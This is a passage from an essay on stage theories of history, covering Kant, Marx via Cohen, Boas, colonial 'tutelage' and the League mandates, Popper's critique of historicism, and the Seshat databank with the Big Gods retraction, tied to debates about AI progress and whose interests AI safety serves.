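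Stage theories don't have to claim that the stages are inevitable. As a reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted, it is far from clear that an irreversible process is an inevitable one. The dodo's extinction can't be reversed, for example, but it might not have happened if sailors had never landed on Mauritius.

### Kant's guiding thread

*Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (Kant, 1784) offers a way to discuss purpose in history without claiming to have found one. Kant observes that individuals pursue their own ends with no common plan, and that the result looks mostly like folly and childish malice. Yet yearly tables of marriages and deaths show regularities that no individual intended, so history at large may have some regularity too.

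Kant proposes to look at history as if nature meant human capacities to develop fully, in the species if not in any individual. That would require a just constitution, which in turn would require lawful relations between states. These capacities develop through the tension between wanting company and wanting to dominate, which he calls unsocial sociability. Rivalry makes people work and invent, and eventually forces them to accept laws. Kant compares people to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for light and air. States go through the same process more slowly, until war and debt exhaust them and they form a league.

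Kant admits that a history written to fit such an idea looks like a novel. He recommends the idea as a "guiding thread" for arranging what would otherwise be a heap of unconnected actions, and denies that he wants to replace the work of empirical historians. Lenczewska, in *Kant on the History and Development of Practical Reason* (2025), explains this through Kant's distinction between two kinds of judgement. In one, we apply a rule we already have to a case. In the other, which he calls reflective, we look for a rule that would make sense of the cases we have. On her reading, Kant's history uses reflective judgement to make events intelligible, without claiming to be empirically accurate.

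Kant doesn't always keep to this. He says that experience reveals "something, but very little" of nature's path, but then says we can confidently infer that the movement is real. He also asks whether it is reasonable to find purpose in all the parts of nature and deny it to the whole. This was a fair question in 1784, because nobody had a good alternative explanation of eyes and wings until Darwin.

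The modest version of Kant's proposal is still tenable after Darwin, because a guide can be useful without being true. In 1795, Kant was still asking how states might end war, and he argued that republics would be reluctant to fight because the citizens who bear the burdens of war would have to consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this argument as part of his case that institutions make progress possible. Political scientists have since found that established democracies have very rarely fought one another. They disagree about why, but the finding does not depend on nature having a plan.

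A natural plan that we assume only as a guide to studying history can't justify a forecast. Kant wanted his history to give "a consoling view of the future", and said that we could not reasonably hope for that future without presupposing such a plan. But if the plan is only a guide, any reason to expect that future has to come from what we find in the history itself.

### Cohen's functional explanation

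In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marx's sequence by arguing that Marx explains property rules by their function, much as a biologist explains birds' hollow bones by saying that they help birds fly.

Explanations like this seem to run backwards, since flying comes after having the bones. Cohen's solution was to explain a change by a fact that is already true before it happens. In the earlier example, a country that now has factories has a rule tying peasants to a lord's estate, and output would rise if they were free to move. According to Cohen, this fact about what a new rule would do explains why the country adopts it. The explanation therefore doesn't require a future event to cause a present one, or anyone to intend the result.

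For this to produce a sequence, productive power must also keep growing. Cohen argued that it tends to, because people live in scarcity and are clever and rational enough to keep better methods when they find them. This growth then leads to the clash Marx described between new methods and old property rules.

The political theorist Jon Elster objected that the benefits of an event don't by themselves explain why it happens. Everyone who buys a lottery ticket would benefit from winning, but that doesn't explain who wins. Elster wanted functional explanations to specify a mechanism. Cohen replied that we can have good evidence for a functional explanation before we know its mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin.

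Cohen's reply is sound in principle, but it helps Marx less than it helped the naturalists, who could see in thousands of species that organs suit ways of life. Marx had only a handful of transitions between kinds of economy, and some cases count against his theory. When western Europe began buying more grain from the lands east of the Elbe in the sixteenth century, the lords there bound their peasants more tightly to the soil. People who gain from old rules often have the power to keep them. Cohen shows that Marx's theory doesn't need to appeal to purpose, but there is little evidence for the theory across most of the sequence it describes.

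### Selection and convergence

Natural selection is the best-understood mechanism that produces direction without purpose. It requires things that differ in ways that affect how well they survive or spread, and some way of passing those differences on. Carneiro's competing villages roughly meet these conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher Philip Kitcher applies the idea to morality. Early human groups lived in harsh conditions and ran into trouble when members ignored one another's interests. Groups whose members could follow a rule against this cooperated better and were more likely to last. Kitcher calls this "progress from" rather than "progress to", because people get away from particular problems without approaching any final state.

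The direction of change under selection depends on the environment. Fish that settle in dark caves tend to lose their eyes over many generations. Among states, competition may reward careful government in one century and large armies in the next. A past trend that came from selection is therefore a reason to expect more of the same only while the conditions that produced it last.

Convergence gives somewhat better support for a general pattern. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, which suggests that such eyes are a good solution to a common problem. People independently began farming in the Middle East, China, Mexico, the Andes, New Guinea and elsewhere within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. A warmer and steadier climate probably made farming possible, and similar needs then led people in distant places to similar methods. Farming therefore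 arose from both an outside event and an internal tendency, a combination that neither Nisbet nor the developmentalists would lead us to expect.

This argument works only if the cases are independent. Three peoples who learned to farm from the same neighbours count as only one piece of evidence. When the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a survey of marriage customs in several hundred societies in 1888, Francis Galton asked how many of them had copied one another.

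Neither selection nor convergence carries over easily from societies to humanity as a whole, because humanity is a single case. Selection requires a population in which some members fail and others continue, and convergence requires several independent histories. Groups within humanity still undergo selection, but it favours whatever helps a group last or spread, and a trait that helps one state defeat another may make the whole species less safe.

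## Eurocentrism and the use of maturity to justify rule

The comparative method let European scholars treat differences between living peoples as differences between earlier and later stages of history. Scholars who applied it to every people they had read about arranged them all in a single sequence, with Europe as the most advanced.

Morgan's ranking of peoples depended on which skills he compared. If he had compared how far they could sail out of sight of land, Polynesians would have ranked well above medieval Europeans.

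The habit persisted even when it contradicted the dates. The novelist Amit Chaudhuri notes in the London Review of Books that the British scholar William Jones called the Indian playwright Kalidasa the "Shakespeare of the East", although Kalidasa lived more than a thousand years before Shakespeare. Chaudhuri also remembers a poster in his Bombay classroom that showed an ape straightening up, figure by figure, into a European human being.

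### Boas on what resemblances prove

Franz Boas, a German-born American anthropologist who had done fieldwork among the peoples of the North Pacific coast, attacked the reasoning behind these rankings in *The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology* (1896). He accepted that peoples who have had no contact with each other often have similar customs. Most of his colleagues took this as proof that the human mind obeys the same laws everywhere, and inferred that all societies had developed along one path, with minor local variations. Boas pointed out that they were assuming the same custom always has the same cause.

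Boas's first example was the totemic clan, a kin group with its own emblem, often an animal. Navajo clans had arisen when independent groups joined, while he had found that clans on the North Pacific coast arose when a growing tribe split up. An observer could not tell from the clans alone how they had formed, so a theorist who assigned both peoples to a "clan stage" would be grouping together clans that formed in opposite ways.

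He described four ways the same geometric pattern could arise. An artist might simplify a drawing of an animal until only a zigzag remained, a technique such as weaving might produce the zigzag by itself, or it might start out as a symbol or just as a pattern. Masks also serve different purposes. Some hide the wearer from the spirit of a disease, some turn him into a spirit who frightens other spirits away, and others commemorate a dead person or belong to a play.

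Boas found the same mistake in theories of the family. Scholars could show that families organized around the father had often developed from families organized around the mother, and they concluded that all father-centered families had. That doesn't follow, just as the fact that some towns grew from villages doesn't mean that all towns did. Governments have also built towns on empty land.

Boas thought simple customs were the most likely to have several origins, so an elaborate resemblance is better evidence of a common cause than a simple one. This concession gives Morgan's stages little support, because most of them begin with a single invention, such as pottery or the bow.

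Boas recommended a slow alternative, in which an anthropologist studies a custom in one small region, sees which neighbouring peoples share it, and works out its actual history there before comparing it with customs elsewhere. He thought some customs in Alaska and Siberia had a common origin, because they occur without a break across the area between, but he would not extend the claim south of the Columbia River or northern Japan. He still hoped to find general laws of culture by comparing many such histories.

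Boas showed that resemblances between societies can't establish a common path, but he didn't show that no such path exists. He placed the burden of proof on anyone who claimed to have found one. His argument also applies to convergence. Several peoples began farming independently, but we can't infer from this that they had gone through the same earlier steps or would go on to the same later ones.

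### The same year, a different age

In *Time and the Other* (1983), the anthropologist Johannes Fabian argued that his colleagues still treated living people as if they belonged to the past. He called this the "denial of coevalness" ("coeval" means belonging to the same age). Diggit Magazine's *Coevalness* illustrates it with stock phrases, such as people living "as if time stood still".

Suppose an anthropologist spends 1975 in a village of coffee growers. She talks to a farmer every evening, and they listen to the news on his radio. Then she goes home and writes that the villagers live by the ancient rhythm of the seasons. Her research depended on spending time with the farmer, but she describes him as if he lived in an earlier age. She may also mislead readers about why he is poor. If he is poor because the world price of coffee fell last year, his poverty is a product of the modern economy,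 and describing it as an early stage of development hides that cause.

*The creation of coevalness and the danger of homochronism*, by the anthropologist Kevin Birth (2008), describes a different problem that can arise from insisting that everyone lives in the same time. People have their own ways of reckoning time and relating the past to the present. An academic anxious to treat the farmer as a contemporary may describe the farmer's life using the academic's own calendar and version of history, and so leave out the farmer's account of when things happened and why they mattered.

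In *Provincializing Europe* (2000), Dipesh Chakrabarty, a historian of South Asia, applies a similar criticism to politics. He argues that stage theories of history reached colonized peoples in the nineteenth century as a way of telling them "not yet". Everyone was supposedly heading for self-government, but Indians and Africans would arrive later and had to wait in an "imaginary waiting room of history".

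The right to vote in India shows how this worked. The British philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that "universal teaching" must come before universal suffrage. In 1931 a committee on the Indian franchise, which had several Indian members, agreed that ideally every adult should have a vote but considered low literacy a very large obstacle. Less than twenty years later, independent India gave all adults the vote, although more than four-fifths of the population could not read. It has held competitive national elections ever since, apart from a period of emergency rule in the 1970s. India's example is enough to show that democracy does not require mass literacy, though literacy may well help voters.

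Nationalist leaders often told Indian peasants to wait, as the British had told the leaders. Chakrabarty finds the same attitude among Marxist historians who sympathized with peasants. Eric Hobsbawm called peasants "pre-political" because they organized through kinship, caste and religion. Ranajit Guha examined more than a hundred peasant rebellions in British India between 1783 and 1900 and concluded that they were political. The rebels called on gods and spirits but also had a realistic idea of who held power over them.

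### Who decides that someone is mature

If a people must wait to govern itself until it is mature, someone has to decide when it is ready. Kant and Mill both used the idea of coming of age to discuss authority, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions.

Kant's *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) defines enlightenment as people's emergence from a minority they have brought on themselves. He uses "minority" in the legal sense of being under age. Minors in this sense can't use their own understanding "without direction from another". Most have the intelligence to do so but lack the courage.

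Kant was suspicious of the guardians who "kindly" offer to supervise everyone else. He compared the people in their care to animals confined to a walking cart, a frame for children learning to walk. The guardians warn them that walking alone is dangerous, although they would learn how after a few falls. If Kant is right, a person's helplessness is poor evidence that he needs a guardian, because the guardian may have caused it. Kant thought the public needs the freedom to argue in print in order to mature.

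Kant did not apply this very widely. He thought officers and taxpayers should obey even while they argued, and in his lectures on geography he ranked white people above all other races. But the essay gives no one the right to keep adults under supervision until they have shown they can manage without it.

Mill spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) defends the principle that society may force people to do something only to prevent harm to others, never merely for their own good. He then exempts children from this principle, along with "backward" societies in which "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", meaning under age.

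Mill considered despotism legitimate for "barbarians", provided that it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. In his view, people who could not yet improve through free and equal discussion should obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they were lucky enough to have one. He thought the despot's authority should end once they could improve through such discussion.

The comparison with children is weak, though. India in 1859 had tens of millions of adults, so Mill can't have meant that its people were literally immature. He must have meant that their institutions and habits did not allow progress by discussion, which is a claim about a society, and someone has to judge whether it is true. The law fixes in advance the age at which a child becomes an adult, so parents can't postpone it. Mill set no such date. In practice the judge would be the ruler, who usually gained by staying, and whose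 subjects had little chance to show that they could govern themselves. (Early in the next century the American psychologist G. Stanley Hall was still writing of "adolescent races".)

### The League of Nations mandates

After the First World War, the victors wrote a similar argument into international law. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations assigned "advanced nations" to govern certain former German and Ottoman territories on the grounds that the inhabitants were "not yet able to stand by themselves". The Covenant calls the welfare of these peoples a "sacred trust of civilization" and the arrangement "tutelage". One English translation of Kant's essay *What is Enlightenment?* also uses "tutelage" for the condition people should free themselves from.

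The terms of each mandate depended partly on the "stage of the development of the people". *From Colonizers to Guardians* (Forji Amin, 2026) describes the three resulting classes of mandate.

| Class | Main territories | Terms under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Former Ottoman lands, including Iraq, Syria and Palestine | Provisional recognition as independent nations, with outside advice and assistance |
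| B | Most of Germany's former African colonies, including Tanganyika, Cameroon and Ruanda-Urundi | Foreign administration, with religious freedom and a ban on abuses such as the slave trade |
| C | South West Africa and former German islands in the Pacific | Rule under the governing power's own laws, as part of its territory |

The South African statesman Jan Smuts did much to design the mandate system. He proposed mandates for lands that had belonged to the Russian, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires, but left out the German colonies because he considered their inhabitants barbarians who could not govern themselves. South Africa had captured one of those colonies, South West Africa, in 1915 and wanted to keep it. The Allies compromised by making it a class C mandate under South African rule.

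The mandate system placed some limits on the governing powers. They had to send annual reports to a Permanent Mandates Commission, and inhabitants of Cameroon and South West Africa petitioned over lost land and forced labour. Forji Amin thinks the fear of embarrassment sometimes restrained the worst abuses. But the commission relied largely on what the governing powers told it and had no right to inspect the territories. Those powers could also veto action against themselves. Britain ran its African mandates much like the neighbouring colonies, and South Africa extended its racial laws to South West Africa.

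Article 22 also gave no test for when a people had become able to stand alone. The commission drew up conditions in 1931, when Britain wanted to end its mandate over Iraq, and Iraq became independent the next year. Elsewhere, a territory's class was a poor predictor of how soon it would become independent. Western Samoa, in class C, became independent in January 1962, six months before Rwanda and Burundi, which were in class B. South West Africa, also in class C, became independent only in 1990, as Namibia. Article 22 put territories in class C partly because they were small or remote, so these dates are an imperfect test of the ranking. But Namibia's delay was due much more to South Africa's refusal to leave than to any lack of readiness among Namibians.

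### A harmful ranking and a false one

There are separate moral and factual objections to these rankings. They helped powerful states rule and dispossess other peoples, and they were wrong about how societies develop. A ranking can be false without serving domination. Condorcet's ten epochs, for example, were doubtful history, but he blamed the "polished nations" for their cruelty to the peoples he placed behind them. States can also use accurate knowledge to dominate others, as they have often done with maps.

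The moral objection would still apply even if some of the facts behind a ranking were true. Suppose that a territory in 1919 had too few trained judges and engineers. Its people might have needed teachers, or loans to build colleges. The shortage alone would not show that they needed a foreign government, much less the one whose army had just taken the territory.

Critics can also commit the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Chakrabarty avoids this. He traces human rights, citizenship and equality before the law to European thought, and points out that Europeans preached these ideas in their colonies while denying them in practice. But Indians used the same ideas to attack both caste and colonial rule, and he considers European thought both indispensable and inadequate for understanding Indian politics.

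The origin of a claim can still affect how far we should trust it. Smuts had good reason to want the inhabitants of South West Africa to be incapable of self-government, whether or not they were, so his opinion was weak evidence. That doesn't prove him wrong, and to find out we would have to look at how those people ran their affairs.

### When "we" means everyone

A stage theory about all of humanity seems to escape the moral objection. If the whole species is immature, no people is behind another, and there is no one outside humanity to act as its guardian. Amodei doubts the maturity of "our" systems, which include American ones.

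The people who acquire the power may not be the people who face the danger, so "humanity is gaining power" and "humanity is at risk" can both be true while "humanity" refers to different people in each sentence. A teenager who drives too fast also puts himself at risk. With advanced AI, a few companies and governments decide what to build and when to release it, and people in countries with no say share the consequences.

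*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a version of this criticism of two 2024 essays, one by Amodei and one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Both address humanity as a whole but express the priorities of the American technology industry, including its view of which risks matter most. Poor countries appear mainly as beneficiaries. Amodei, for example, suggests that AI could help raise income per head in sub-Saharan Africa to China's current level within a decade. Even if that forecast proves right and people there welcome the result, they would have had no part in choosing the path.

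*The Compulsory Imaginary* also argues that treating advanced AI as the next stage of history makes alternatives to it look "anachronistic" rather than wrong. Fabian described whole peoples being treated as behind the times in a similar way. Here the label is applied to anyone who disagrees, so their objections can be dismissed without being answered. This criticism is effective against the claim that the next stage is inevitable, but has much less force against the more modest claim that powerful AI is likely.

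Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), two of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, raised some of these concerns in *Decolonial AI* before the current generation of AI systems. They drew on the idea of "coloniality", patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They criticized the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from 2017, for discussing autonomous weapons without recognizing that conflict zones in developing countries would be affected first. They also noted that in 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows that the three countries thought ignored their interests.

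The most specific charge Mohamed and colleagues make is "ethics dumping", in which companies test risky systems in places with weak legal protection. One example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections. They write that it chose these countries partly for their weak data laws and meant to use its tools later in Britain and the United States. The dates only partly support this, since the Kenyan election came after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first victory. Another of their examples, predictive policing in New Orleans, took place in a rich country. Exploiting weak safeguards is wrong whether or not a place has a colonial past, though that past may help predict where it will happen.

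They recognize that dividing the world into powerful centres and powerless margins can oversimplify it, and that critics can end up speaking for the people they want to defend. One of their proposals is "reverse tutelage", in which those at the centre learn from those at the margins.

In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) object that debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, often treat its social effects as the same for everyone. They think AGI would at best give people everywhere the same access to knowledge and essential services, and at worst make people in much of Latin America, Africa and South Asia irrelevant to the world economy. In the worst case, humanity could become richer and better able to control its technology, and so look more mature as a whole, while hundreds of millions of people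 lost what influence they had.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West took its own wealthy white elite as the model of what a human being is. The paper argues that calls for AI safety and for preventing human extinction still leave Black people unprotected, and that the justifications for those calls are rooted in the subjugation of Black people.

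The claim about protection is plausible for many harms, because safety rules written for one group can miss harms to another. It is less plausible for extinction, since a measure that prevents extinction protects everyone from at least that. The claim about the root of these calls risks the genetic fallacy, which is judging an argument by its origin. An argument that an AI system might escape its developers' control doesn't obviously depend on any particular idea of who counts as human.

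Disputes like this often depend on what kind of risk people have in mind. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini for moving between weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly distinguishing them. It also finds that people who warn about AI use terms loosely, and proposes using "existential risk" mainly to mean the risk of human extinction.

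On that definition, the "we" who would die is everyone, although some people would have far more say than others over how much risk to accept. The broader definition can also cover a permanent worldwide tyranny, and in that case "we" is much less reliable, because the tyrants would be part of humanity too and might be content with the result.

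## Whether a stage theory can be tested

Critics of stage theories often complain that no evidence could count against one. If a society skips a stage, defenders of the theory call it an exception. If it stays the same for a thousand years, they call it "arrested", and if it goes backwards, they say it is in transition. Smith protected his four stages this way when he dismissed North American maize as a seasoning, and so did Morgan when he wrote a separate entry for the Americas to keep his grade of middle barbarism. Even the philosopher Karl Popper, who pressed the complaint harder than almost anyone, called ancient Sparta an "arrested tribalism", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes.

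A theory that fits every possible history gives no reason to expect one future rather than another. But it can be reasonable to keep a theory and look for another explanation when a case doesn't seem to fit. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Two of them kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and worked out where it must be. An observer in Berlin then found Neptune there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports the philosopher Imre Lakatos's point that nobody would have given up Newton's theory if the search had failed, since astronomers could have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt. Astronomers later looked for another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. They never found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the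 oddity.

In both cases the excuse included a new claim that people could check with a telescope. Some excuses for stage theories can be checked too. If North Americans had no herds because they were too few to run short of game, as Kames said, then American peoples with denser populations should have kept herds. The people of central Mexico were very numerous and had none, so his excuse failed, but it was respectable because it could be tested. Calling a society "arrested" is respectable only if somebody says what arrested it and where else the same cause should have had the same effect.

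### Popper's two arguments

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the idea that social scientists should predict the course of history by discovering its laws. One of his arguments depends on the difference between a law and a trend. A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold. For example, a thread that can carry only one pound will break under a two-pound weight. A trend is something that has happened in a particular place and period, and it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes Popper's discussion of Marx's view that machinery and other means of production tend to accumulate. Popper says we would hardly expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought that believers in laws of history never tried to imagine the conditions under which their favourite trend would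 stop.

Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead only because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions. History doesn't repeat itself like that, and we have only one instance of it. He wrote that we could not foresee that a caterpillar would become a butterfly by watching only that caterpillar, however carefully.

Popper's other argument is that nobody can predict the future course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and scientific methods cannot be used to predict what people will discover later. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Someone in 1900 trying to forecast how great powers would deal with each other in 1960, for instance, would have needed to know about nuclear fission, which was not discovered until 1938.

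This argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out every forecast. As naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* points out, Popper himself said that it allows predictions about what will happen under stated conditions, such as those economists use to test their theories. Some features of the future also depend very little on new discoveries. For example, everyone who will be seventy in 2090 is already alive, so demographers can say a fair amount about how many there will be.

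The argument is also weak against predictions about countries that are catching up. In 1960 an economist could have a good idea of what South Korean engineers might soon learn about making steel, because Japanese and American engineers already knew it. The argument applies fully to societies at the frontier of knowledge, and to humanity as a whole, which has nobody ahead of it to learn from.

### Extending a curve

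Processor clock speeds illustrate Popper's point about trends. From the early 1970s to the early 2000s, manufacturers raised the number of cycles a processor runs each second from under a million to about three billion. Then the rise nearly stopped. It had depended on engineers lowering the voltage of transistors as they shrank them, and once they could no longer do so, faster chips ran too hot. The number of transistors on a chip kept climbing. Anyone who had extended both trends in 2000 would have been right about transistor counts but badly wrong about clock speeds, and could not have told from the curves alone which forecast would fail.

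Forecasts of AI progress often extend curves of the same kind, such as the scaling laws that Amodei describes. These trends depend on continued spending on chips, enough electricity to run them, usable training data and a supply of new ideas, and perhaps on other conditions that nobody has noticed. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, argued that forecasts based on trends are unreliable because forecasters can never be sure they know all the conditions a trend depends on. They therefore can't say how long it will last.

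Using Popper to dismiss these forecasts would be unfair, though. He never said that trends are about to end, and people who extended the AI curves in recent years have mostly done better than those who expected them to flatten. A forecaster makes a conditional prediction, the kind Popper approved of, by saying what AI systems will be able to do in two years if developers keep adding computing power at the present rate. Because we don't know the conditions, progress could also speed up rather than slow down, for instance if AI systems take over more of the research that improves them.

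None of this shows that humanity is passing through a stage, since a trend need not have phases. Anyone who divides the curve into phases needs a reason other than the curve itself.

### Dunning's reply to Popper

*In Defense of Developmental Sociology*, by the British sociologist Eric Dunning, replied that the development of societies is not a single case. Every war and king is unique, but so is every star, and astronomers have still worked out how stars develop by comparing many of them. Sociologists study structures such as tribal societies, feudal societies and industrial nation-states, and there are several examples of each.

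Popper acknowledged that tyrannies arose in both ancient Greece and modern Europe, but thought the circumstances too different for one to guide our understanding of the other. Dunning suggested comparing Greek tyrannies with one another, and Hitler's Germany with Mussolini's Italy and Franco's Spain. Anyone who finds a pattern in some of these cases can test it on the rest.

This is a good answer to Popper for theories about societies, as long as the societies haven't simply copied one another. It doesn't work for a theory about humanity as a whole, because humanity is still a single case.

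Dunning also thought Popper had confused the form of knowledge with its content. According to Comte's law of three stages, a field whose practitioners explain things by hidden essences will later have practitioners who look for observable regularities. We can predict this change without knowing which regularities they will find, much as a forecaster can predict that AI systems will pass a certain test without knowing how their developers will manage it. So Popper's premise about future discoveries is true, but it rules out fewer predictions than he thought.

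Dunning was less convincing when he claimed that Comte's law is testable. He argued that people can check it against every science and society, since each should go through the same three stages. But Comte allowed the stages to overlap, influence one another and oscillate, so it is hard to think of a history that would contradict the law. Part of Dunning's evidence for the theological stage was that he found it difficult to imagine early people thinking in any other way.

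Computer science might be a counterexample. It grew out of the mathematics of the 1930s, and nobody ever explained algorithms as the work of gods. A defender could say that computer science didn't need to go through the stages because mathematics already had, but the theory would be more convincing if Comte or Dunning had said beforehand when a new science can skip the stages for this reason. Dunning conceded that systematic testing of Comte had hardly begun.

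He also gave up much of the theory. He denied that the stages are irreversible, and he claimed only that each stage is a prerequisite for the next, as farming may be for cities. A stage need not lead to the next one, so knowing what stage we are in would tell us something about our past but very little about our future.

### Rostow and the late starters

Economic historians could check Rostow's theory against figures. By his account, British investment should have at least doubled during the take-off, to more than 10 per cent of national income by 1802. One of them, Nick Crafts, later estimated that investment was about 7 per cent in 1780 and 8 per cent in 1801, and that it passed 10 per cent only around 1820. Investment did roughly double, but over some seventy years, starting well before the supposed take-off.

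The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron tested the claim that later countries follow the path of earlier ones. His essays in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) compare European countries that industrialized at different times. Early British factory owners mostly paid for their machines, which were fairly cheap, out of savings, profits and loans from people they knew. German industrialists a few decades later wanted mines, ironworks and railways, which cost more than most families could raise, so large banks provided the money and often helped to run the firms. Russia in the 1890s was poorer still, and its banks were too weak to do the same, so the state taxed the peasants heavily and put the money into railways and heavy industry.

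Rostow thought countries had to meet much the same preconditions before they could take off. Gerschenkron found that latecomers had used substitutes for the preconditions they lacked. He also found that the more backward a country was when it began to industrialize, the more its industry tended to grow in a sudden spurt, with large plants, an emphasis on heavy goods and little improvement in what ordinary people could buy.

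Countries that industrialized later took a different path partly because Britain had gone first. They could buy British machines and hire British engineers, and they had to compete with British factories. Because earlier cases influence later ones in this way, we can't treat countries' histories as repeated runs of one process, as we can with acorns growing into oaks.

Gerschenkron's rule has exceptions. Italy was backward by his standards, but he found that its industrial spurt around 1900 was weaker than the rule implied, which he blamed partly on bad tariff policy. We can recognize Italy as a problem for the rule only because he had said what backwardness should lead to.

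### The Seshat databank

Researchers can now compare many more societies than Gerschenkron did. In 2018 a team led by Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, published an analysis in the journal *PNAS* of 414 societies from the last 10,000 years. The data came from Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information. The team picked thirty areas, three from each of ten world regions, so that each region had one place where complex societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. They coded 51 variables and grouped them into nine characteristics:

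- the population of the society
- its territory
- the size of its largest settlement
- its levels of hierarchy
- its government
- its infrastructure
- its use of writing
- its kinds of texts
- its forms of money

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of measurements that captures the most variation between cases. If pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in all of them, for example, a single overall mark will contain most of the information in a school report. Turchin's team found that one combination captured about three-quarters of the variation between societies. Societies with large populations generally also had more officials, more writing and more developed money, and this held across very different parts of the world.

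That is strong evidence that these traits tend to go together, although some of the agreement comes from the choice of variables, since a society of five thousand people can't have a city of a million. But a single dimension doesn't show the order in which societies acquired the traits. The team could have found much the same dimension if half the regions had adopted writing before money and the other half had done the reverse.

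Quite different societies can also have the same overall score. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) filled gaps in the Seshat data by a different method and found that 271 societies fell into five clusters within two broad types. Some societies of different types had similar complexity scores. Miranda and Freeman interpret the types as configurations that suit certain social and ecological conditions, not as steps on a single path. A defender of stages could still find some support in the two types, because they suggest that societies settle into a few stable forms.

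Societies also move down the scale, though *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases in complexity have been more common than decreases. This pattern is a fairly well-supported trend in Popper's sense.

*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* uses the Seshat data to support something closer to a stage theory. It finds that societies first grew in size, then improved their ways of handling information and exchange, and then grew again. This order is plausible because rulers of a large territory soon lose track of who owes them what unless someone keeps records. But the researchers found the pattern in the same data that support it, so testing it would require societies they hadn't looked at. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a survey of the mathematical study of history, counts eight quantitative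 studies of social complexity. Six of them use Seshat, so a mistake in the databank could affect most of this research.

### How missing records can create a sequence

One argument about Seshat concerned how its researchers should treat missing evidence. According to the "Big Gods" hypothesis, belief in gods who punish people for mistreating one another helped strangers cooperate, and so helped large societies form. If so, these moralizing gods should appear before the largest increases in complexity, or at least alongside them. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) reported the opposite order, with the gods appearing in its data only after societies had reached about a million people.

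Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) examined the original team's code in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. Of the 801 observations in the analysis, 490 had no information about moralizing gods. The original team had counted each of these as a society without such gods, without saying so in the paper. Most of the gaps came from smaller societies without writing.

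We know about ancient beliefs mainly because someone wrote them down, and writing usually comes with large, complex societies. If small societies had believed in moralizing gods all along, the data would still have shown that belief appearing late. In the Hawaiian data, for example, moralizing gods first appear with the arrival of Europeans, who recorded what people believed.

Beheim and colleagues then moved the first appearance of moralizing gods back by one century, the smallest unit in the data, and the result reversed. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* replied that the change was unfair for places where conquerors or missionaries had introduced the gods, because it dated the belief to before their arrival. Beheim and colleagues reran the test on the six regions where this hadn't happened and got a result similar to their earlier one.

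The Middle Yellow River Valley in China was the only one of the twelve regions in the main comparison where moralizing gods were recorded as absent before they were first recorded as present, and some historians disputed that record too. Turchin, in *they call it coding errors*, defended the Chinese sequence by arguing that the early Shang state already had at least a million people.

Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper in 2021. According to Retraction Watch, they accepted that they should have labelled the earlier cases as absent or inferred absent when they coded the data, instead of converting unknowns during the analysis. They also said their improved data still strongly supported the original conclusion. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he objected less to the conclusion than to their lack of openness about how much data was missing.

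In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) used more data and a different statistical method, and again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing religion. Some critics objected that many of the new "inferred absent" labels had no basis in the historical record, and that the method couldn't show what caused what. In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) pointed to more than 400 pages of notes and tables justifying the labels. They argued that warfare and productive farming drove the growth of both large societies and moralizing religion.

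The original order may therefore be right, but the 2019 paper didn't establish it. Nor do we know that the gods came first. Beheim and colleagues estimated that they probably emerged 600 to 1,400 years before their first appearance in Seshat, but this estimate comes from a statistical model and covers centuries for which there are no data. Archaeologists have a similar problem with objects. Stone tools survive while rope, baskets and wooden tools mostly rot, so the surviving objects can suggest a sequence that never happened.

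### *The Dawn of Everything* and its critics

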